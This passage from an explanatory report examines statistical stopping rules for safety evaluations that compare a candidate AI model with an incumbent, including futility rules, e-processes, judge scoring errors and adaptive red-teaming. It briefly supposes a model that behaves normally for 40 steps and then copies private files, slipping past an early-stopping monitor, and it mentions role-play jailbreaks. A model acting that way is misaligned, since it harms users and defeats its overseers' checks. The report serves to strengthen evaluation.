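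Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can't add information about families that the developer never tested. In Qiu's study, resampling whole repositories gave nominal 95% intervals that covered the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository, the intervals never covered the true score, because every resample contained the same repository. Anglin found that resampling both the groups and the texts within them was more accurate than resampling groups alone when each person had written a moderate number of texts, but too cautious when each had written only a few. With very few families, the developer has to use a correlation from earlier tests or write more templates.

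## How do predictive rules compare with other ways of ending an evaluation early?

A predictive futility rule mostly saves prompts on candidates that will fail, while other methods save them on candidates that will pass or on scores that are already precise enough to publish. The methods also have different guarantees, so a large saving from one is little evidence of another's value.

| Method | When the developer stops | Guarantee | Main requirement |
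|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive futility rule | Certification has become unlikely | No added false certification | A valid final test |
| Group-sequential test | The result is clear at a planned look | False certification within 2.5% over all looks | Looks planned in advance, independent prompts |
| Precision stopping | The estimate is precise enough | An interval no wider than the target | A model that fits the data, prompts in random order |
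| Anytime-valid test | The evidence reaches a fixed level | False certification within 2.5%, however many looks | Results that earlier ones don't help to predict |
| Cutting single runs short | The outcome of one run looks predictable | None for the final decision | Past runs that resemble the new ones |

### Group-sequential tests

A group-sequential test lets the developer certify a candidate at any of several planned looks. Because repeated looks raise the error rate, each look requires stronger evidence than a single test would. Pocock's boundary uses the same critical value at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is very strict early on and close to the usual critical value of 1.96 at the end.

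The running example has looks after 400 and 1,000 prompts per version. Pocock's critical value is about 2.19 at both looks, so the candidate passes at the first look if it has given at least 2 fewer harmful responses than the incumbent, or at the end if it has given at most 8 more. The O'Brien–Fleming critical values are about 3.11 at the first look and 1.97 at the end, so the candidate needs at least 8 fewer harmful responses at the first look or at most 10 more at the end. The table compares these boundaries with the 10% futility rule, using the normal approximation.

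| Rule | Power, equally safe | Average prompts per version, equally safe | Average prompts per version, at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 87% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pocock | 83% | 760 | 990 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 87% | 930 | 1,000 |
| 10% predictive futility | 85% | 973 | 640 |
| Pocock with 10% futility | 81% | 730 | 630 |

Which rule saves more prompts depends on how safe the candidates are. If four in five are as safe as the incumbent and the rest are at the margin, the futility rule saves 9% of the prompts, Pocock's boundary about 20%, and the two together about 29%. Using both lowers power by 6 points, so a developer who wanted to keep the original 87% would need a larger test, which would use up some of the saved prompts.

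Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used recorded answers from a public leaderboard, starting with 600 questions and adding 100 at a time. An evaluator who accepted an uncertainty of ±2.5 points needed about 20% of the roughly 14,400 questions, while one who accepted ±1.5 points needed about half.

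Most of that 80% saving comes from accepting a less precise score. The width of an interval depends mainly on the number of questions, so an evaluator who knew the target width could have planned a test a fifth as long and saved nearly as much without checking the results partway through.

The comparisons between models are closer to a release decision. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models and stopped each comparison when one model was significantly better. If the models differed by more than 2 points, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the questions. If they differed by less than 1.2 points, the test typically needed the whole benchmark. The method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, although the method could use more than 1,200 questions.

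Arviv and colleagues also list futility stopping among their rules, and they used it in one case study. In it, a team wants to replace its current model only if the new one is at least 2 points better. The test ends when the data show such an improvement with 95% confidence, or when the improvement looks unlikely. Over 100 random pairs from the top 15 models, the test used 63% of the questions on average. The paper gives no formula or threshold for "unlikely". It also doesn't report how often the rule stopped a model that would have succeeded, so the 37% saving can't be weighed against any loss of power.

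The method also assumes independent observations, so a developer whose prompts come in families would have to use the corrected standard errors and information fractions at every look.

### Precision stopping

The AISI software optstop stops sampling when its estimates are precise enough. It stops repeating a prompt once it has a precise enough estimate of that prompt's success rate, and it stops testing a model on a task once the estimated average over prompts is precise enough. If the interval around an estimate is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking, a fallback rule ends the sampling.

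Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three kinds of score, each at low, medium and high performance. The yes-or-no scores came from mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions answered by older OpenAI models. The other scores came from a writing benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could use at most 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens. Each setting had roughly 2,000 trials, with about 200 prompts repeated ten times each. Pilditch ran every trial and recorded where optstop would have stopped, so the shortened and full results came from the same responses.

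The rule would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and by at most 0.022. The reduction in trials was largest for continuous scores, at about 95%, and averaged 73% for yes-or-no scores, which carry less information per response.

Pilditch's experiment ran each prompt ten times, so a stopping rule could save many trials by cutting repetitions. The running example has no repetitions, so a similar rule would have to save trials by skipping prompts. Some of the savings in Pilditch's experiment also came from skipping prompts, because the continuous settings stopped after 54 to 142 trials, before a single pass through the 200 prompts. That may be acceptable for an average writing score, but a safety evaluator may want to run every prompt at least once in case one exposes a new weakness.

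Pilditch also tested whether the shortened and full scores were equivalent, meaning within 0.02 of each other. The pooled difference over all nine settings was 0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to 0.003. The test was inconclusive for three of the settings individually, so the evidence is stronger for the average across settings than for each one. The test compared two measurements of the same model, so it doesn't show that one model is as safe as another.

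Even when each version's score is precise, the difference between them can be uncertain by more than the margin, leaving a non-inferiority claim unresolved. If the developer stopped testing each version once its 97% interval was narrower than 5 points, which would take about 360 prompts, an equally safe candidate would pass only about 45% of the time, compared with 87% in the full test.

The developer could set the precision target on the difference instead. To keep the 87% power, the 95% interval for the difference would have to be about 3.8 points wide, which takes about 1,000 prompts per version at the planned harm rates. Precision stopping then sets the sample size when the harm rate is not known beforehand, and the developer still has to compare the upper bound with the margin at the end. A small drawback with yes-or-no scores is that a low observed harm rate narrows the interval, so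 a candidate with a lucky start reaches the precision target sooner.

### Tests that allow a look after every prompt

An anytime-valid test does not need the schedule of looks that group-sequential boundaries depend on, because its error limit covers every possible stopping point at once. Many such tests use an e-process, a running score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and, if the null hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever someone stops.

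Statisticians often describe the score as a gambler's wealth. For the running example, pair one response from the candidate with one from the incumbent. Let $D_i$ be 1 if only the candidate's response is harmful, −1 if only the incumbent's is, and 0 otherwise. One possible e-process is

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1 + 0.3\,(0.03 - D_i)\bigr].$$

A pair multiplies the wealth by 1.009 if the two responses don't differ, by 0.709 if only the candidate's is harmful, and by 1.309 if only the incumbent's is. If the candidate is worse by exactly the margin, $D_i$ averages 0.03 and the expected multiplier is 1. If it is worse by more than the margin, the expected multiplier is below 1. So a gambler who bets that the candidate is acceptable can't expect to make money when it isn't.

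Ville's inequality is a theorem that limits the chance of such a score *ever* reaching 40 to at most 1 in 40. The developer can therefore certify the candidate as soon as $W_n$ reaches 40, with at most a 2.5% risk of false certification. This limit covers the whole sequence, so it holds whether the developer checks once or after every pair. If the score is still below 40 after 1,000 prompts, the developer can also add more, which would have invalidated the original test.

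This freedom reduces power. With a limit of 1,000 pairs, the score for an equally safe candidate would reach 40 about 73% of the time, by a normal approximation, and the test would use about 660 pairs on average. Pocock's boundary has 83% power and uses 760 pairs on average. Without a limit, an equally safe candidate would eventually pass, after about 810 pairs on average.

Correlated prompts also invalidate the e-process. If the candidate has just failed on one prompt from a template, it will probably fail on the next, so the bet on that next prompt is no longer fair. The developer can instead bet once per family, replacing $D_i$ with the family's average difference.

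*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses an e-process to compare a changed model with its original. Both models answer the same prompts, and software scores the responses for toxicity. The bets come from a small neural network trained on the earlier batches. The researchers trained three small open models further to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered copies of each. For the copies of Llama 3 closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of trials with 2,000 prompts. When the researchers compared each model with itself 24 times, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%, which means at most one false alarm per model.

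However, this test puts the burden of proof on the person claiming a change, because its null hypothesis is that behaviour has stayed the same or shifted by no more than a set tolerance. A candidate that passes has only avoided detection, as in the harm-detection tests that many system cards describe. The test can also raise an alarm when a candidate becomes *less* toxic, because it measures change in either direction.

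*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* presents SERPANT, which ranks models by building an e-process for each pair from people's preferences between their answers. It limits the chance of any false claim across the whole ranking and uses a tournament scheme to direct new comparisons to the models that are hardest to separate. SERPANT could reduce the need for human judges, but human preference is a poor measure of safety because people may well prefer an answer that helps them do something harmful.

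The amount of data needed for an anytime-valid guarantee also depends on how many separate results the developer wants. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares one test of an average over categories with separate intervals for every category. In a simple case with equally important categories, the data needed to show a given average difference grows at least in proportion to the number of categories, so eight categories would take at least eight times as much data. But if the developer only wants to certify that the candidate passes on each of several planned mixes of categories, it can test each mix at the full error level. Zhang and colleagues' rule for slices uses the same principle.

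### Predicting the verdict of the planned test

Conditional power can also justify stopping for success. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (February 2026), Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker calculate the probability that the planned test will reject the null hypothesis, assuming that the null is true for the remaining data. In the running example, this means predicting the results on the last 600 prompts as if the candidate were the full 3 points worse. If certification is almost certain even then, the developer can certify immediately.

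The developer might certify when this probability reaches 95%. To pay for the extra chances to pass, it lowers the error level of the final test from 2.5% to 95% of that, or 2.375%. The reasoning is short. Suppose a candidate is at the margin. Of the tests in which the forecast ever reaches 95%, at least 95% would end in certification if they continued. Since only 2.375% of all tests end that way, the forecast can reach 95% in at most

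$$\frac{0.02375}{0.95} = 0.025$$

of them. This holds for any number of looks, provided that the forecast is an exact conditional probability. Lan and colleagues used the same argument in 1982. Holmes and Walker extend the method to tests with unknown variances or no simple probability model, where the argument no longer applies directly, and use simulation to set the threshold. Simulation can also find a less cautious threshold when the argument does apply. In one of their examples, the threshold fell from 95% to 88%.

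The final pass mark hardly changes. In the running example, the candidate can still give at most 10 more harmful responses than the incumbent. But the rule rarely stops the evaluation early. For it to stop after 400 prompts, the candidate would need at least 20 fewer harmful responses than the incumbent, so if the incumbent has given 20, the candidate must have given none. After 800 prompts, the candidate would need at least 3 fewer.

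Holmes and Walker simulated a test with a planned 500 observations and 90% power. When the planned effect was real, the test stopped after 384 observations on average, and about 2% more data would make up for the lost power. With 510 observations, their method had 91% power and a representative e-process had 44%. This comparison is unfavorable to e-processes, because the gap depends on the bet. A bet designed for exactly the simulated effect would have had nearly 80% power by a normal approximation, although nobody knows the true effect in advance.

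For their futility rule, the developer reverses the assumption and predicts the remaining results as if the candidate were as safe as the incumbent, then stops if the planned test would still fail with at least 99% probability. This is a rule based on conditional power under the planned difference, with a 1% threshold. It requires the planned difference but no prior, and the forecast still uses that difference even when there is evidence that it is wrong.

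The same reasoning limits false stops. An equally safe candidate fails the complete test about 13% of the time, so the rule can stop at most 0.13/0.99, or about 13%, of its tests. The supplement to the paper suggests keeping this limit near 1%, which is impossible for a test with 90% power, because the limit can't fall below the test's 10% failure rate. But at most 1% of the stopped tests would have succeeded, so the rule reduces power by at most about 0.13 percentage points, even with a look after every prompt.

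A rule this cautious saves little early in the test. After 400 prompts, it would stop the test only if the candidate had given at least 29 more harmful responses than the incumbent, compared with 11 under the 10% predictive rule. A candidate at the margin would almost never be that far behind. If applied at 800 prompts, the rule would stop about 63% of such candidates, but only a fifth of the test would remain.

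The evidence for both rules comes from simulated data and medical trials, not from language models. The main example from real data is a reanalysis of a stroke trial with over 19,000 patients. The forecast probability of a difference between patients with and without aspirin passed 95% after 7 months of a 15-month analysis.

### Cutting single agent runs short

The methods described so far reduce the number of responses but leave each response complete. EarlyEval, a system by Shi and colleagues, instead shortens individual agent runs. It monitors an agent working on a task and predicts whether the agent will succeed. If the prediction is confident enough, EarlyEval ends the run and records the predicted outcome as the score.

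The researchers trained one classifier to predict that a run will succeed and another to predict that it will fail. The classifiers use signs such as repeated edits, error messages, test results and, where available, overlap with a known solution. The training data came from more than 21,000 agent runs on three benchmarks. For each agent they evaluated, the researchers trained the classifiers only on runs by the other agents.

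EarlyEval removed 13% to 26% of the steps, and 89% to 97% of its predictions were correct. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, it stopped about 35% of runs early and its predictions for them were correct 95% of the time, so nearly 2% of all the tasks received a wrong score. Some of the errors cancelled out, and an agent's overall success rate changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. The ranking of the 16 agents stayed almost the same.

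An error of 1 point matters little when ranking agents that differ by much more, but it is a third of the margin in the running example. If the predictions made a candidate at the margin look 1 point safer than it was and left the incumbent's score unchanged, the risk of false certification would rise from 2.5% to about 15%. Running more tasks wouldn't remove the bias. A new version may also misbehave in ways its predecessors didn't, for example by acting normally for 40 steps and then copying private files. A classifier trained on the predecessors could end that run at step 20 and record it as safe.

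A developer can still end some runs early without adding errors. If a single harmful action makes a run count as harmful, the developer can stop the run as soon as one occurs, because its score can no longer change. The developer can also use predicted outcomes in a futility forecast, because even an inaccurate forecast can't raise the risk of false certification. The developer would pause the runs, make the forecast, and finish every run if the test continued.

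### How close the evidence comes to a safety comparison

The case study by Arviv and colleagues is closest to the procedure in the running example. It compares a current model with a possible replacement, sets a required difference in advance and allows a stop for futility. But it measures accuracy on questions about images, and it requires the new model to be 2 points better, whereas the running example requires it to be no more than 3 points worse. Richter and colleagues compare versions on a safety measure, but their test stops early only when it finds a change. Zhang and colleagues use the right burden of proof, but their test has a fixed size.

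None of these studies applies a predictive futility rule to a safety comparison between two versions. The savings and false-stop rates in the running example are calculated, and the closest measured figures come from medicine.

A developer could begin to fill this gap by recording where the futility rule would have stopped each of its own completed tests, as Pilditch did with optstop. The savings would be clear fairly soon, but the false-stop rate would take much longer to measure. Among 20 acceptable candidates, a rate of 4.5% would produce about one false stop and a rate of 10% about two, which is too small a difference to tell the rates apart.

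## What can be said about a model whose evaluation was stopped?

Suppose after 400 prompts per version the candidate has given 36 harmful responses and the incumbent 20. The observed gap is 4 percentage points and predictive power is under 1%, so a developer with a 10% threshold stops the test. The candidate may still be acceptable, because with a flat prior there is a 26% chance that its true gap is below 3 points.

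To show that the candidate is unacceptable, the developer would need a lower confidence bound above 3 points, which takes about 48 harmful responses against 20. The 10% rule stops the test at 31. A candidate whose test stops with 31 to 47 harmful responses has not been shown to be acceptable within this budget, but it has not been shown to be harmful either. Both kinds of candidate stay out of use, but one shown to be harmful needs repair, while one whose test was stopped early may need only a larger test. If four in five candidates are as safe as the incumbent and the rest are at the margin, about 23% of those the rule stops are as safe as the incumbent.

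### The observed gap overstates the harm

A test stops for futility only if the candidate has done badly so far, usually partly through bad luck, so the observed gap tends to overstate the true one. In the running example, equally safe candidates that the 10% rule stops have an average observed gap of 3.2 points, although their true gap is zero. The average is 3.4 points for stopped candidates that are truly 1 point worse, and 4.0 for those that are 3 points worse. Candidates with quite different harm rates therefore look much the same once their tests have stopped. The overstatement is small only for candidates so bad that the rule nearly always stops them.

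*A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect in medicine, where trials that stop for futility tend to underestimate a treatment's benefit. Trials that pass their futility look tend to overestimate it, but by less. A candidate at the margin that passes the 400-prompt look finishes with an average gap of 2.4 points instead of 3, so a developer that published only its completed tests would make its candidates look safer than they are.

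Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for the selection that early stopping introduces. Among stopped tests of equally safe candidates, the usual 95% interval contains the true gap only about 44% of the time. In the rest, it lies entirely above zero, so the candidate wrongly appears to be worse. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs II* (2024) found a milder version of the problem in simulations of a medical trial that could stop early for benefit. When the trial stopped early, the standard 95% interval contained the true effect less than 91% of the time. An exact interval that accounted for the stop contained it 97% of the time, but was about three times as wide.

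A conditional interval contains the true gaps that could plausibly produce the observed result *among tests that stop*. For the candidate with 36 harmful responses, the ordinary interval runs from 1.0 to 7.0 points and the conditional one from −2.7 to 7.0, so the developer can't rule out that the candidate is as safe as the incumbent, or safer. If the candidate had given 31 harmful responses, barely enough to stop the test, the conditional interval would have no useful lower limit.

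Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*, find no consensus among statisticians about which correction to report, and note that most trials publish unadjusted results. They advise against conditional corrections as a default because these remove only part of the bias, add variance and can reverse the direction of the estimated effect. They also describe an interval based on ranking results by the stage at which a trial stopped. With only one interim look, that interval is identical to the ordinary one for any test that stops at that look.

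The bias may also be modest in practice. *Impact of lack-of-benefit stopping rules on treatment effect estimates* found only a small bias when trials stopped recruiting patients to a treatment, and it shrank further if doctors followed the existing patients to the planned end. More data reduces the effect of an unlucky start. If each version had answered 700 prompts by the time the developer stopped, scoring the 300 answers not yet scored would lower an equally safe candidate's average gap from 3.2 points to 1.9. Analysing new prompts on their own would avoid the bias, but 200 per version would leave an uncertainty of more than 4 points in either direction.

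### What to report

Reports of stopped medical trials often leave out information readers need to judge the decision. Walter and colleagues surveyed 52 trials stopped for futility. In 58% of them, the investigators had not set a stopping rule in advance, and 29% of the reports left out who had made the decision. Only five reports mentioned conditional power as a criterion. In two trials, the investigators claimed futility without reporting any interim analysis. Where Walter and colleagues could calculate conditional power, it was usually low, so most of the decisions were probably reasonable, but readers had to take them on trust.

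Under *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, authors should give the reason for stopping, the people who decided, any outside factors and the funder's role. A developer is its own funder, and a release date or a shortage of computing capacity is the kind of outside factor that readers should know about. For the candidate above, a short report might read:

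> We planned to test each version on 1,000 prompts, with one interim analysis after 400, and to stop if predictive power, calculated with a flat prior, fell below 10%. At the interim analysis, the candidate had given 36 harmful responses and the incumbent 20. Predictive power was 0.7%, so the evaluation team stopped the test. The candidate's observed rate of harmful responses was 4.0 percentage points higher than the incumbent's (ordinary 95% interval 1.0 to 7.0; adjusted for the stop, −2.7 to 7.0). We could not determine from this test whether the candidate is within the 3-point margin. Nobody overruled the stopping rule. This was our second attempt at certifying this release.

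Outsiders can use the raw counts to repeat the forecast with their own priors. If the developer overrides the rule and continues, it should also report that decision and the interim counts. Asikanius and colleagues describe repeated confidence intervals, which suit a test that is still running because they hold simultaneously at every planned look. With Pocock's critical value of 2.19, the interval at the 400-prompt look would run from 0.6 to 7.4 points.

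Counts are useful only if the reader knows what the developer counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour for four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figures give the share of prompts with a problem but not the share of responses, which is what users would experience. In a preliminary review of nine safety disclosures from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the nine reported how strongly results on related prompts were correlated.

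### Rare harms

Suppose the candidate gives a dangerous response to 1 prompt in 1,000. The full evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$) of finding the problem, and stopping at the interim look, after 400 prompts, cuts that chance to 33% ($1 - 0.999^{400}$). If the candidate had ten such weaknesses, the developer would find about three by the interim look and about six by the end. After an early stop, the engineers would fix the common failures that led to it but miss several rare ones that they could have fixed in the same patch.

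Comparing two versions on such a harm takes far more data than finding an example of it. If both have a harm rate of 0.1% and the margin is 0.1 points, 80% power at a one-sided level of 2.5% requires

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999}{0.001^2} \approx 15{,}700$$

independent prompts per version. With a design effect of 1.9, it takes nearly 30,000. A look after 40% of the 15,700 would find about six harmful responses from each version, and the 10% rule would stop the test if the candidate had given about six more than the incumbent. A few scoring mistakes could decide the result.

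A test that stops because of results in one category may have found no failures in another, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model is safe there. If 40 of the first 400 prompts were about biological weapons and none produced a harmful response, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate in that category would still be about 7%. If the category had 400 prompts and no harmful responses, the bound would be 0.75%, and with 1,000 prompts it would be 0.3%.

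Kaur calculates how far a run with no failures should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, a clean run shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. A tenfold shift takes 458 prompts when the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds, and Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence. The harm rates are assumptions, and the calculation requires roughly independent prompts, but it shows how weak the evidence from a short clean run is. With 400 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure shifts the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.6, while no failures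 shifts them towards the lower rate by only 1.2.

A model may also refuse a prompt many times before complying, so a few responses per prompt can miss rare failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) collected five responses from small open models to each of 5,694 safety prompts, then 150 more in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the overall rate of unsafe responses was nearly the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the prompts with no unsafe responses from Qwen in the first run, 16.0% had at least one in the longer run, compared with 3.8% for Gemma 3n E4B.

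A short test can therefore estimate the average well and still miss many of the prompts that cause failures. After a stop, the developer could spend some of the saved budget looking for them. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model to rank the apparently safe prompts by risk, using only the early results and the prompts' wording. Retesting the top 10% found 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma, compared with 10% for a random choice. The developer can use these failures to guide repairs but can't count them in the estimated harm rate, because the retested prompts were chosen for their predicted risk.

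Optstop, AISI's stopping software, has a safeguard for rare events. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, it multiplies the width of the credible interval by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 points effectively becomes 1 point. Pilditch tested this on synthetic data with an actual success rate of 0.65%. Sampling stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7% when the safeguard was off, and after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8% when it was on.

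That test set the safeguard to switch on below 10%, but the default is now 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% would not have triggered the safeguard at the default setting, so the software might still have stopped too soon. The safeguard also applies only to low scores. It would switch on for a model with a 0.1% harm rate if evaluators score harmful responses as 1, but not if they score safe responses as 1, because the same model's score would then be 99.9%.

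### When attackers learn

The forecasts so far rely on later attempts resembling earlier ones, but red-teamers build on whatever has worked. Suppose an attacker fails 40 times and then finds a role-play that succeeds in 15 of the next 20 attempts. After the 40 failures, a beta-binomial forecast with a uniform prior would have given the next attempt a 2.4% chance of success, and 15 successes in the next 20 almost no chance.

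When a candidate model is compared with an incumbent, attackers' learning can bias the forecast in either direction. Attackers who practise on the incumbent then test the candidate with their best attacks, so it looks less safe than it is and the rule may stop its test. If they already know the incumbent well but still have to discover the candidate's new weaknesses, the candidate's early results will look too good.

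Kaur proposes counting a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. An expert who makes 100 attempts, each informed by the last, has run one trial, and a second trial needs a new attacker or a fresh start with no shared knowledge. The developer could then forecast the results of the remaining campaigns from those already finished. But campaigns are expensive. With 20 campaigns per version, about a third of them successful, the difference in the versions' success rates has a standard error of 15 percentage points.

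A developer can learn more from a campaign than from a prompt, provided the campaign separates safe models from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the campaign breaks safe models 85% of the time, the factor is only 1.5. To measure how often a campaign breaks unsafe models, the developer needs a reference model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports one.

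Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed a test for auditors who choose each case in light of earlier results. Let $V(S)$ be the system's average score on a subgroup of inputs $S$, where higher is better, and let $q$ be the lowest acceptable score. At step $t$, the auditor picks a subgroup $S_t$ and draws a case from it. The test has two null hypotheses:

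$$H_0^{\text{model}}:\; V(S) \ge q \text{ for every subgroup above a minimum size,}$$

$$H_0^{\text{auditor}}:\; \text{for some } \tau \le m,\; V(S_t) < q \text{ for all } t \ge \tau.$$

The model's null hypothesis is that the system has no serious weakness, so rejecting it shows that one exists. The auditor's null hypothesis is that this auditor will have found a weakness within a budget of $m$ cases and will keep testing it, so rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit. If the auditor can reject neither, the audit is inconclusive, which is the closest equivalent of a futility stop. Each hypothesis has its own e-process, which stays valid because the auditor places each bet before seeing the result.

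Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can do better than chance at rejecting the auditor's null before the budget $m$ runs out, since the auditor might still learn how to find the weakness. An auditor can stop as soon as it has proved a failure, but it can't pass the system early just because it has found none so far.

A pass also depends on the auditor's skill. In simulations with a deliberately weakened science model, an auditor who knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 cases to prove it, while auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed the faulty model. Zhou and colleagues warn against calling a system robust after a weak audit. The two hypotheses become exact opposites only if the auditor's method is certain to find any weakness eventually, and then only as the budget grows without limit. Their experiments measured accuracy against a fixed standard, so the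 method would need changes before a developer could use it to compare the safety of two versions.

### Errors and disagreements in scoring

A judge that makes the same mistakes on both versions makes a harmful candidate look better. If the judge catches a share $s$ of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable ones, the expected observed gap is

$$(s-f)(p_C - p_I).$$

With $s$ at 80% and $f$ at 2%, a true gap of 3 points appears as 2.3, and the risk of false certification rises from 2.5% to about 8%. If the judge's error rates differ between the two models, the rule can instead stop good candidates too often. For example, if the judge wrongly flags 1% of the incumbent's acceptable responses but 3% of the candidate's, the 10% rule will stop about a third of equally safe candidates, up from 4.5%.

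Real judges can be much worse than this. When one of the authors scored 200 responses for the Broadwater study, the automated judge agreed on 80% of them. The published figures imply that the judge flagged 17 (16%) of the 104 responses that the author considered acceptable. At that error rate, a judge scoring a model with a 5% harm rate would flag about 19% of responses, and four in five of those flags would be wrong. The error rate may be lower on ordinary responses, since nearly half of this sample were failures.

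A developer can estimate $s$ and $f$ from responses that people have also scored, then tighten the pass mark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proves that this can keep the Type I error of a certification test for a single model at the chosen level, even though the judge's error rates are uncertain. Power falls as the judge gets worse. To compare versions, the developer would need separate estimates for each.

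Even with human labels, someone still has to decide what should count as harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two of Meta's older Llama models under an automated attack. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the model and the evaluator, a spread nearly twice the 3-point margin. Changing only the cutoff on one judge's five-point scale moved the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

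The choice of evaluator also changed the comparison between the models. According to one author's human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's. One classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and another gave 3.5% and 7.7%. If Llama-2 were the incumbent and Llama-3 the candidate, with a 3-point margin, the candidate would pass under the first classifier and fail under the second. It would also narrowly fail under the human labels, because 520 responses per model are too few to show that it is within the margin.

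Some of the disagreement came from errors, such as flagging refusals that mention bombs. The rest reflected different ideas of harm. Some evaluators count any response that goes along with the request, while others count only those that could plausibly hurt someone. The first group would count an obviously absurd fake news story as a success, and the second would not. In a review of 76 red-teaming papers, Wan and colleagues found that 30% gave no definition of harm and only 7% developed their own.

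Researchers are advised to publish the criterion, the judge's instructions and the cutoff, and to consider reporting results under more than one evaluator. Adding a human evaluator to a stopped test takes fairly little work. The candidate and the incumbent have produced only 56 flagged responses between them, and a person could read them all in an afternoon, along with a random sample of the other 744 to look for harms that the judge missed. The developer should plan this review in advance and apply it to tests that pass as well, because rescoring only the stopped candidates would give them a second chance to pass.
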